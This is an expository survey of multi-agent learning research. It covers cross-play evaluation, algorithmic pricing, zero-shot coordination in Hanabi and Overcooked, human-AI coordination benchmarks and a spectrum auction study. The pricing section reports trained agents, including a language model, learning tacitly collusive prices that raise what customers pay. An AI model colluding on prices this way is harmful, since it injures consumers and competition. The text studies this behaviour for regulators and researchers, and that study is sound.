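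Among the 11 that remained, agents from different seeds of the same implementation averaged 4.89, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. Changing the code as well as the seed made no measurable difference, so the usual shortcut looks reasonable for this method.

It is unclear how far that result extends, because the study covers one game, one base algorithm (PPO) and one coordination method, and the method's purpose is to remove arbitrary conventions. The 95% interval for the first average runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so a gap of a few tenths of a point is possible. One team also made all 22 versions through deliberate changes, whereas separate teams might read the same description differently. Forkel and colleagues found that in Hanabi, agents trained with different entropy bonuses coordinated almost perfectly only if the bonuses were high enough and close to each other, so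 some settings can matter.

### Seeds and clustered scores

Cross-play scores often fall into clusters, because two runs either share a convention or don't. In the coordination game, every pair scores 10 or 0, so an average of 5 matches no pair's score. The experimenter should look at the whole matrix, or at least a histogram, before averaging.

A small number of runs can miss a cluster. If one run in ten settles on an unusual convention, eight runs have a 43% chance of missing it, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A few odd runs can also dominate the average. In one of the implementations that Wolski and colleagues kept, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents, and 36 of the 56 off-diagonal entries involve at least one of those three seeds.

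This overlap makes the usual error bars too narrow. Eight runs give 56 cross-play entries, but these are not independent, since every run appears in 14 of them. Suppose 90% of runs of the coordination game settle on A and the rest on B. The expected cross-play score is 8.2. Treating the 56 entries as independent gives a standard error of about 0.5, but the average's actual standard deviation across sets of eight runs is about 1.7.

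Forkel and colleagues recommend using each run in only one pairing. Eight runs of a two-player game then give four independent scores, so the ordinary standard error formula is valid. The average over the full matrix is also unbiased and slightly more precise (its true standard error is 1.7 in this example, against 1.9 for four pairs), but its standard error has to be estimated differently, for instance by leaving out each run in turn.

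Playing more games with the same agents does not solve the problem. Forkel and colleagues can simulate 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second, but training one more pair of agents takes them over 40 hours. They used the usual formula for their own main Hanabi results, partly because they could not complete enough training runs to avoid it.

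## Pricing agents whose collusion depends on the training partner

Two agents that learn to set prices against each other often charge far more than the competitive price. Economists call this collusion only if each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to punish a cut. Since 2020, researchers have disputed whether trained agents learn to punish price cuts or merely settle on a convention with the partner they trained with.

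### The standard experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, designed the experiment that most later studies copy. Two sellers of similar products set their prices at the same moment, period after period. Seller i sells

q<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>(2 − p<sub>i</sub>)/0.25</sup> / [e<sup>(2 − p<sub>1</sub>)/0.25</sup> + e<sup>(2 − p<sub>2</sub>)/0.25</sup> + 1]

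units at a price of p<sub>i</sub>. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the seller earns (p<sub>i</sub> − 1)q<sub>i</sub>. The final 1 in the formula represents customers who buy from neither. If the sellers met only once, the equilibrium price would be 1.473, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.925. The profits below are the author's own calculations from the formula:

| Prices | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns |
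|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Both charge 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 cuts to 1.60, seller 2 stays at 1.775 | 0.353 | 0.227 |

Each seller is an independent Q-learner with 15 possible prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its only input is the two prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It discounts profit by 5% per period and tries a random price with probability e<sup>−0.000004t</sup> in period t, which is 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Training stops once neither seller's highest-valued price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

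Over 1,000 sessions, the sellers gained on average 85% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned policies. Both sellers had been charging 1.78. The other seller responded to the cut by charging about 1.54, and both prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. The cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3 to 4%. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts.

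Calvano and colleagues had other evidence too. Sellers without memory, which cannot punish, priced close to the competitive level. Sellers that gave less weight to future profits also charged less, and their profit gain fell to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. After a small forced price cut, both sellers next charged even less than the cut price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop is a punishment, because prices that were only drifting back to their resting point would not fall further first.

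### Re-pairing the sellers

In the same paper, Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different training sessions and let them keep learning, but without exploration. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the sellers adapted. They settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit than before.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also switched learning off, so their cross-play test measures only the trained policies. They used 20 prices and trained pairs of sellers at eight cost levels, which reached average profit gains between 70 and 87%. When sellers were paired with others they had not trained with, their profits fell to the competitive level on average and stayed there however long they played. If the new partner also had a different cost from the training partner, the profit gain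 was on average 72% lower than in training.

The cause was overfitting to the partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues compared two pairs of sellers that had learned the same high price. One pair returned to it from every possible combination of prices, while the other got stuck elsewhere from some of them. When they matched a seller from one pair with a seller from the other, the new pair could settle at several combinations of prices, but never at the shared high price. Having learned the same high price was not enough, because each seller also relied on how its original partner returned to it.

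Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each seller remember only its own last price. Training produced high profits at only some of the cost levels, but wherever it did, profits were almost the same against a rival the seller had not trained with. They call this robust collusion, but it follows almost directly from the design, because a frozen seller that cannot see its rival's price follows the same path whoever the rival is. Such a seller also cannot punish a price cut, so a rival could undercut it indefinitely without risk, and the high prices are therefore not collusion in the economists' sense.

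Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on the original 15 prices with 1,024 pairs. They measured prices instead of profits, using an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.669 with the training partner and 0.134 across 2,000 random pairings with strangers, a fall of 80%. In 7.4% of the new pairings, prices were below the competitive level. The index was about the same, at 0.138, for sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price.

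The price index and the profit measure give more similar results than their values suggest. An index of 0.669 corresponds to a price of 1.775, which yields about 86% of the possible profit gain because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. An index of 0.134 would yield about 22% if both sellers charged the average price. These percentages are close to those that Calvano and colleagues reported before and just after re-pairing.

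### Does the price war deter undercutting?

A seller that punishes violations could still fail to collude with new partners, for instance because it treats their unfamiliar prices as violations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore also tested how the original pairs respond to disturbances. They reproduced the price war that follows undercutting in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. But when they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, its partner also lowered its price, to about 1.51, in 960 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had found the same in 2024. These price wars could still be punishment, since a seller could punish any departure from the agreed price, upwards or downwards, but they are not specifically a response to undercutting.

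The return to high prices is even weaker evidence. When two frozen sellers have a one-period memory, each pair of prices always leads to the same next pair, so their prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers (89%), all 225 possible starting price pairs led to the same final price pair or cycle, so these sellers would have returned to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had already reported that 92% of their sessions returned from every starting point, and had taken this as a sign of robust cooperation.

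To see how much of this comes from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave 1,024 untrained pairs random tables of values. These pairs returned to their earlier prices after 70% of forced price cuts, in 14 periods on average, while trained pairs returned after 99%, in about five periods. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, and it usually leads to higher prices. A pair that punishes price cuts could have the same properties, so the test weakens the return as evidence of punishment but doesn't show that punishment is absent.

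In another test, the trained sellers faced a scripted rival that charges a high price until someone undercuts it, then prices competitively forever. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers undercut it. This confirms that they do badly with unfamiliar partners, but it provides little evidence about how they treat the partners they trained with.

A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. On average, it gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed each seller's exact best response to its own partner, holding the partner's strategy fixed and accounting for all its reactions. Switching to this best response raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and by 94% in the most extreme case. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and both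 sellers were doing so in only one pair.

A partner's response can make a single price cut unprofitable without deterring a longer plan. Suppose a seller earns 10 per period by cooperating and 15 in the period when it undercuts its partner. If it then returns to its old policy, it earns 8 in each of the next five periods before prices recover, so it gains 5 and loses 10. But if some other price would bring the partner's price back up after one period, the seller gains 5, loses 2 and can do the same again.

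This also helps to explain why Calvano and colleagues found both sellers playing best responses in about half of their sessions, with an average loss of only 0.2% from suboptimal choices. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the procedure, it tests whether a seller would gain by changing one price and otherwise keeping its learned policy, and only in on-path situations. It would not detect gains from a plan that leaves the path and then departs from the learned policy again.

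Part of the gap could come from differences in training. The 1,024 pairs learned for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts, whereas the original sellers learned until their policies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by the original rule, the best deviation still gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but they suggest that longer training reduces it without eliminating it.

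### Fading exploration and finer price grids

If undercutting can be this profitable, the sellers must have failed to discover it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute this to declining exploration. As random prices become rarer, the pair spends nearly all its time at its usual prices, and the table entries for other situations stop changing. Many of those entries date from when the partner was still experimenting. Late in training, a seller that experiments usually tries one unusual price and then returns to its old policy. This deviation is unprofitable, and the seller rarely tries the sequence of unusual prices that a profitable one needs.

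Early training may also explain why almost any disturbance leads to low prices. Calvano and colleagues set each seller's initial estimates to the profits it would earn against a rival that picks prices at random. By the author's calculation, the best price against such a rival is about 1.58. A seller that had learned little about a situation since then would therefore charge about 1.58 there, whether its partner had just raised or lowered its price. Calvano and colleagues observed a similar price, 1.54, after a cut from 1.78. This explanation also makes the overshooting less surprising, since a seller can jump to about 1.58 even after a tiny cut.

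With more prices to choose from, the same amount of exploration has to cover more situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso predicted that this would weaken coordination, and trained 1,024 pairs on each of several price grids for two million periods:

| Number of prices | Table entries per seller | Average price index |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 |
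| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.23 |

The index fell as predicted, but the results on the finest grids may reflect unfinished training more than coordination. With 200 prices, a seller has four times as many entries as periods in which to update them. The best response to a random rival is a price of 1.58, which corresponds to an index of 0.24, and the sellers ended up almost exactly there. Results on these grids also varied very little between pairs, as expected if most sellers had barely moved from their starting estimates.

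Calvano and colleagues trained sellers with 100 possible prices until their policies settled and still found a profit gain of 70%, whereas an index of 0.24 corresponds to only about 37%. A finer price grid therefore weakens coordination much less if training runs long enough. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, studied a different market, where sellers take turns setting prices. He found collusive equilibria when there were few possible prices, but with more prices the learners increasingly ended in cycles that were still above the competitive level.

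### The case for genuine collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, defend the original reading by separating genuine collusion from spurious collusion, in which sellers charge high prices only because they haven't learned that a cut would raise their profit. They trained some sellers of identical products with random exploration. Others started with unrealistically high estimates of what every price would earn, and tried each price until the results lowered its estimate. This second group kept prices high even with no memory or with little weight on future profit, so punishment could not have been the reason. Sellers that explored at random priced competitively under those conditions, but earned more than 80% of monopoly profit when they had memory and gave future profit enough weight.

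This is the best evidence that expected reactions matter, because a general failure to learn would not disappear when the sellers became impatient. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not test the effect of impatience, since they keep the discount factor at 0.95 throughout. In reply to the finding that sellers also punish price rises, Calvano and colleagues say that standard punishment strategies do so too, though they call it "puzzling" that agents should learn this by trial and error.

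Both sides agree that the original pairs keep prices high and that a simple price cut usually loses money. By the 2023 definition, collusion is spurious when sellers miss opportunities to earn more, and the best-response results show that nearly all the audited pairs missed some. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the deterrence as incomplete because it is genuine against a one-period cut but spurious against the best deviation. Their results cover one type of learner in one simulated market, and sellers that use neural networks might learn more effective threats.

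### Sellers that adapt after deployment

A company would probably train its pricing software in advance and then let it keep learning in the market. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied whether collusion survives if each company chooses its software in its own interest. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and sorted them by how well they colluded with their training partners and how well they withstood a best-responding rival. Each company chose a type of policy and a learning rate, and its agent then played an unfamiliar rival for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

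When both companies had costs of 1, in one equilibrium they chose policies that had colluded in training but were easy to exploit, and combined them with fast learning. Their profit gain reached about 70%. In another equilibrium, they randomised among several options and had a profit gain of about 50%. Collusion can therefore re-emerge within months between agents that had not trained together, even if every company acts in its own interest.

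Collusion was much less robust than in the original experiment. When the horizon was shorter or the agents started with pessimistic estimates, companies moved towards policies that are harder to exploit, and collusion weakened. When one company's costs were 20% lower, it did better by competing, and collusion largely broke down. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 76% even when one seller's costs were half the other's, but their sellers had trained together with identical settings. Luo and colleagues also found no credible threats among their trained pairs.

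Language models could collude too. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, different instructions and records of earlier play, and had it choose among four prices for 50 rounds. Two of the six combinations of instructions and records produced equilibria close to full collusion. With one of these two, the model sometimes restored high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly offering them. The smaller GPT-5 nano mostly priced competitively from the start.

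Other researchers doubt that competitors would choose matching software without some contact. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) point out that the standard experiment commits both companies to the same algorithm, settings and starting time, although another pricing rule would earn more. They think this much synchronisation would probably require an explicit cartel agreement, and see little reason yet for competition agencies to be overly suspicious of pricing software that nobody designed to collude. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found that it was hard for all agents to earn above-competitive profits when their learning settings differed. They cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which argued in a brief that sharing an algorithm or agreeing on its settings would already be illegal.

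### What a regulator or analyst may infer

Customers pay the higher price whether or not the threat of punishment sustains it, so a regulator needs to settle the dispute about punishment only if it wants to prove collusion rather than harm. A price war after one seller cuts its price is not enough to prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues note that authorities could subpoena pricing software and test it in a simulated market, which they cannot do with human managers. The test should include forced price rises and a best response to each seller's policy, as well as one-period price cuts.

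The regulator could also pair each company's agent with independently trained rivals. A large fall in prices would show that the original agents had adapted to each other. Luo and colleagues suggest that unusually strong collusion with little adaptation may be a sign of earlier coordination, since agents that had trained together reached profit gains above 80% with almost no further learning. But agents can also adapt to each other through months of ordinary competition, so the regulator would need training records to distinguish this from coordination. Prices that stay high against independently trained rivals would not clear the companies either. Eschenbaum and colleagues warn that competitors could coordinate on the design of their software, such as what it remembers, and then train it separately.

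Breaking up a pair of agents that trained together, for example by requiring one company to retrain its agent in isolation, should lower prices at first. The effect may be temporary if the agents keep learning.

An analyst forecasting prices should match the simulation to how companies will train and use their software. If companies train their agents separately and then freeze them, the relevant forecast is the price between agents that did not train together, which is about 1.53 in the standard market, compared with 1.775 for agents that did. If the agents will keep learning, the analyst should simulate that period too and report how quickly prices rise, because prices in the first week could be very different from those in the first year.

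## How to train agents that can coordinate with strangers

Developers often can't train an agent with the partners it will later meet. Hu and colleagues give the example of car makers whose self-driving vehicles will share the road. The companies can agree in advance on a learning method, but each trains its own agent, and the agents must work together the first time they meet. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination and usually measure it by cross-play.

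A small game from Forkel and colleagues shows the difficulty. The action names below fit an example in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), where two robots heading towards each other can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Both robots receive the payoff in the cell:

| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 goes right | Robot 2 slows down |
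|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes left** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Robot 1 goes right** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Robot 1 slows down** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Robots that train together learn to swerve to the same side and get a reward of 2. About half of all runs settle on left and half on right, so robots from different runs crash half the time and average a reward of 0. A robot that slows down gets a reward of 1 with any partner.

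### Symmetries and other-play

A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's situations, observations and actions that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. Here, swapping "left" and "right" for both robots is a symmetry. A policy respects this symmetry if the swap doesn't change it, which means it goes left and right with equal probability. Always slowing down also respects the symmetry, because both probabilities are zero. Always going left breaks it, and a stranger can't predict that choice from the payoffs.

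Self-play maximises J(π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>), the average payoff when the agents follow π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub>. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, maximises

J<sub>OP</sub>(π) = E<sub>φ</sub>[ J(π<sub>1</sub>, φ(π<sub>2</sub>)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, including the one that changes nothing, and φ(π<sub>2</sub>) is the partner's policy after relabelling. If both robots always go left, the partner's "left" becomes "right" half the time, so the value is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. Going right also has a value of 0, and slowing down has a value of 1. Other-play therefore selects slowing down.

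Other-play can still leave a conditional tie. If the robots swerve with probabilities s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, the other-play value is 1 − s<sub>1</sub>s<sub>2</sub>, which is at its maximum whenever one robot always slows down, whatever the other does. Two runs could therefore each produce a different robot that always swerves, and those two robots would average 0 if they met. Trembles break this tie, and so does using a single policy for both robots.

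Training needs little new code and works with any self-play algorithm. At the start of each episode, the program picks a random relabelling for each agent and applies it to what that agent sees and does. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the names of the five colours, which the rules treat alike. A hint about blue can't come to mean "discard your first card" if the partner may see blue as red. Shuffling the colours raised the average cross-play score of their basic method from 2.52 to 15.32. For a version that also learned to predict whether its own cards were playable, the score rose from 17.65 to 22.07.

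Shuffling colours removes only private codes that depend on a particular colour, so some codes remained. For example, one agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Hu and colleagues argue that other-play is the best method that designers can agree on if they share no names for actions. Without shared names, any method is equally likely to produce each relabelled version of a policy, and other-play finds the policy that does best under this constraint.

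The programmer has to know the game's symmetries, which are harder to identify in some games than in Hanabi. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) used Overcooked V2, a version of the cooking game in which each agent sees only part of the kitchen. Agents trained with shuffled ingredients still had conventions tied to fixed positions. When they centred each agent's view on itself, other-play's average cross-play return was 117, while an earlier study had reported 47. Programs can also try to learn the symmetries, but Forkel and colleagues note that the existing method finds only approximate ones and may miss some.

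### When other-play has several best answers

Hu and colleagues assume that other-play has a single best policy. Treutlein and colleagues show that it may have several, which do badly when paired with one another. In their example, two agents each choose between two identical levers in each of two rounds. They get 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other chose.

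In the first round, strangers can only guess. If they match, they can use that to coordinate in the second round, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Each plan has an other-play value of 0.5, because the first round averages 0 and the agents match in the second round whenever they matched in the first. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they never match in the second round after matching in the first, and their average is −0.5. In the experiments, other-play learned the two plans equally often.

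Treutlein and colleagues propose a shared tie-break. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, scores them with a function that all the designers share, and keeps the one with the highest score. The score must not depend on the levers' names, so the program rewrites each record of play, replacing the first lever that appears with 0 and the next new one with 1. Repeating a lever then gives "0, 0" and switching gives "0, 1". A neural network with fixed random weights turns each record into a number, and the policy's score is the average over many games.

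If both plans are equally common, a batch of K policies has a 2<sup>−K</sup> chance of lacking the preferred plan, which is 25% for two policies and 0.4% for eight. Treutlein and colleagues used batches of up to 32, and cross-play scores came close to the theoretical best.

They prove that this method is optimal under a formal version of the problem, but reject it as a solution. Designers who can agree on a network with random weights have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. A shared preference for simple behaviour, such as repeating what worked, would be easier to defend.

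Sometimes none of the best other-play policies is sensible. In another lever game, one agent has an extra task in a later round, so the two agents can be told apart. The best other-play policies then have one particular agent switch levers after a failed first round, but nothing in the game indicates which agent should switch. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to guess again. They propose that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the boundary is vague. Wolski and colleagues' comparison of 11 implementations of other-play is a step towards testing methods this way.

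### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) avoids arbitrary conventions without a list of symmetries. A simple game can illustrate the method. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob does not. Alice can signal "on" or "off" at no loss, give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or end the game for 1 point. If she doesn't end the game, Bob either guesses the pet, which gains the team 10 points if he is right and loses it 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess for 1 point.

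Agents trained together use the signal as a code and get 10. If Bob comes from a training run with the opposite code, he and his partner get −10.

In off-belief learning, an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, but assumes that everyone will play the newly learned policy from now on. If the reference policy acts at random, Bob treats Alice's signal as uninformative about the pet, so he declines and signalling is worth 1. Showing him the pet is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so Alice shows it to him.

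The paper proves that all training runs with the same reference policy converge to the same result. In Hanabi, this training produced agents that scored 20.92 without any conventions. The new policy can then serve as the reference for another round of training. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) explains that agents from the first round use only the literal content of past actions, while agents from later rounds infer more from them. These later agents do acquire conventions, but the conventions are much the same across separate runs.

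Forkel and colleagues' version reached an average cross-play score of 24.30 at the sixth level, but one run took more than 240 hours. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that the method also needs a simulator that can play out imagined histories.

### Training with a high entropy bonus

In November 2025, Forkel and colleagues showed that ordinary PPO can do as well with an entropy bonus far above the usual level. They prove that in every finite cooperative game, once the bonus's weight exceeds some threshold, policy gradient converges from every starting point to the same policies, which respect all the game's symmetries. Cross-play scores between separate runs therefore equal self-play scores.

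The proof assumes that the agents store their policies in a table and follow the exact gradient continuously. The first version also covered learning in separate, noisy steps, but that part contained a mistake and is now presented only as a conjecture.

The robots show why the result is plausible. Without a bonus, the average payoff has two equal peaks, one where both robots go left and one where both go right. Entropy has a single peak, where all actions are equally likely. If entropy has enough weight, the sum has only one peak too. That peak must respect the symmetry, since swapping left and right would otherwise produce a second one. (In games with several rounds the picture is only approximate, because PPO's updates no longer climb a single function.)

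The author calculates a threshold of about 1.1 for the robot game, within the range of 1.0 to 1.2 that Forkel and colleagues found by experiment. At that weight, each robot slows down 45% of the time, goes left 27% of the time and goes right 27% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.70. Rounding to the most probable action after training makes both robots slow down every time and raises the payoff to 1. Rounding helps because, at the resting point, an agent's most probable action is its best reply to its partner's unrounded policy.

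The result holds for an entropy bonus calculated separately for each round, as in PPO. Suppose that swerving to the same side leads to a second round with ten actions, none of which earns a reward. A bonus for entropy over the whole game rewards the agents for reaching that round, because they can add more entropy there. A larger bonus therefore gives them more reason to break the symmetry.

In Hanabi, the higher bonus had little effect on self-play scores and a huge effect on cross-play. These scores are for rounded policies, with a high weight of 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five:

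| Players | Weight 0.01: self-play | Weight 0.01: cross-play | High weight: self-play | High weight: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The previous best cross-play score for two players was 24.30. With five players, a different network design nearly eliminated the remaining gap between self-play (23.73) and cross-play (23.59). Networks that remembered only their latest observation needed much larger bonuses, perhaps because they rely on specialised codes to pass on information.

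The method fails if good play depends on a reliable partner. In the pet game, bonus weights between 8.1 and 8.5 led Alice to show Bob the pet. If showing the pet lowers the payoff by 8 instead of 3, doing so is still the best policy that respects the symmetry, with a payoff of 2. But at any weight high enough to remove the code, Bob plays so randomly that Alice prefers to end the game for 1. Off-belief learning should still find the better policy, because it has Alice assume that Bob will name the pet he sees.

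Forkel and colleagues give a second example, in which two agents get 3 for matching on either of two actions, 2 for matching on a third and 0 otherwise. With a nearly random partner, the first two actions look better. After rounding, strangers who use them match only half the time and average 1.5, although the third action would give them 2. The lever game has the same problem, since with a random partner each ordinary lever is worth 0.1 and the odd one 0.09, so a high bonus favours the ordinary levers. Other-play correctly chooses the third action in the first game and the odd lever in the second.

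In Yokai, the self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn. A larger bonus also did not stop free-riding in the kitchen that Qu and colleagues studied, but strategic risk aversion did.

### When strangers need a shared cue

Sometimes several options are identical, so agents that avoid arbitrary choices have no basis for coordinating on one. In Benintendi and colleagues' Card Alignment Game, two agents see five cards. After seven steps of deliberation, each privately picks one, and they get a reward of 1 if they picked the same card. During other-play training, the program shuffles the cards' colours and positions separately for each agent.

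Ordinary PPO agents solved this game with their training partners but did no better than chance (one time in five) with strangers. Other-play agents were at chance even with their training partners. High entropy bonuses, with weights up to 100,000, did not improve coordination with strangers either.

Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, adds a cue. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image. At every step, the program passes this map to the partner, translated into the partner's relabelled view. An extra training loss encourages each agent to attend to the objects its partner is about to attend to. For one agent at one step, it is

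−Σ<sub>e</sub> q(e) log p(e),

where p(e) is the share of the agent's attention on object e, and q(e) is the partner's upcoming focus on it, with sooner steps counting more.

MATE agents picked the same card 87% of the time with training partners and 82% with strangers. Without other-play, the partner's map or the extra loss, the rate with strangers fell to chance.

MATE agents can communicate while they play and the others cannot, so this comparison does not show that MATE is a better way to train silent agents. With identical cards and no information about the partner, no method could beat chance. More usefully, separately trained agents could understand the signal without having agreed on a code. However, a partner has to transmit its attention in the right format, which a person or another company's agent would not normally do. Training also requires a detector for relevant objects, and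 the experiments included only AI partners.

In a foraging game where two agents must collect each apple together, MATE's average cross-play return was 0.446, compared with 0.229 for PPO. In Overcooked V2, MATE averaged 132, compared with 125 for a high entropy bonus and 117 for other-play. MATE's lead in Overcooked V2 is uncertain because the other two averages have standard errors above 10.

Chirra and colleagues reported higher scores in November 2026 without training a neural network for the game. They asked language models to write a policy as a program that would work with unknown partners, and to improve it by testing it with itself. On the same kitchen layout, programs from separate runs averaged between 174 and 197, depending on the model. In a layout where partners must form a convention during play, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 218, while other-play had scored −11.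 In Yokai, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 with one another, compared with 4.8 for other-play agents.

Separate runs of one language model share knowledge and habits, so they are not complete strangers. But Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by different companies' models also worked together. Memorised solutions seem unlikely to explain this, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six kitchen layouts.

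### Human partners

People usually have existing conventions. If everyone already swerves right, a robot that does the same gets a payoff of 2, and one that slows down gets 1. Other-play cannot learn to swerve right, because it treats left and right as interchangeable.

Experienced Hanabi players often assume that their partner will hint only at cards that can eventually be played. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which the language model Gemini 3 Pro hinted at two cards, one of them a useless duplicate. Its partner, GPT 5.2, relied on the convention, took both cards to be playable and played the duplicate.

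*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard test for this problem. The researchers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from a website whose players follow a set of strategies called the H-group conventions. They trained networks to imitate these players, but the imitators were fragile in unfamiliar situations, and in three-player games with copies of themselves they scored zero about 70% of the time. The researchers therefore continued training with PPO, adding a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour, which cut zero scores to below 0.4%. The resulting two-player "human proxies" still predicted people's moves 63% of the time.

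Entrants may train on 3,079 published games. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, and each entrant must register in advance for a single evaluation of 1,000 games. The first two-player results were:

| Agent | Average score with the proxies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitator of the published games | 19.41 | 20 |
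| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary PPO | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model, given the conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| Imitator of the published games | 2.12 | 0 |

A team that makes three mistakes scores zero, which explains why other-play's average is so far below its median. Off-belief learning did best among the methods that used no human data, but enough human data can help a lot. A best response to a model trained to imitate the full collection averaged 22.59.

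The proxies represent players who know one family of conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues say direct games with people are still needed. In Hu and colleagues' study, board game club members scored higher with the other-play agent than with the self-play agent on 15 of 20 decks and lower on three. They still lost all their lives in 45% of their games with the other-play agent.

A builder can also train an agent to recognise a partner's convention during play. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relabellings as other-play for this opposite purpose. The method trains an agent with a fixed group of partners and repeatedly relabels their conventions. An agent learning to direct traffic, for example, would meet drivers who stop at red and others who stop at green or blue, and would have to work out which kind it faced.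 In Hanabi, this raised scores with unfamiliar partners by up to 17%. The agent needs time to observe its partner, so the method can't prevent a mistake on the first move.

If people have written their conventions down, the builder can use the text directly. Chirra and colleagues gave their language models the basic H-group conventions. When paired with a bot that follows these conventions, the programs the models wrote did better than earlier zero-shot methods. In self-play and cross-play, they did worse than the best trained agents. The researchers then trained agents by self-play while steering them towards the actions such a program would choose. These agents roughly matched the best self-play and cross-play scores, and had the highest scores with both the bot and the human proxies.

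## The steps applied to a spectrum auction

In Canada's 2021 auction of the 3500 MHz band, if several bidders asked to give up licences in the same round, the auctioneer processed their requests in random order. d'Eon and colleagues used trained bidders to predict what would change if the auctioneer split those requests into single licences. Their study combined secondary rewards, trembles, rounding and NashConv, so it shows how these steps work together.

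### The clock auction and the rule under test

A clock auction sells several products at once. Each product is a group of interchangeable licences, such as all the licences of one quality in one region. In every round the auctioneer announces a price for each product, and each bidder states how many licences it wants at those prices. If bidders want more licences of a product than there are, its price goes up. When no product has excess demand, the auction ends and the bidders buy what they last asked for.

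An activity rule stops bidders from holding back early and rushing in late. Each licence carries a number of eligibility points, and a bidder's total may never rise from one round to the next. The auctioneer also refuses any request that would push demand for a product from above supply to below it, because licences would then go unsold. Together, these rules can leave a bidder unable to swap one product for another. If the auctioneer accepts only part of the bidder's request to drop licences, the bidder may not have enough points for the replacement.

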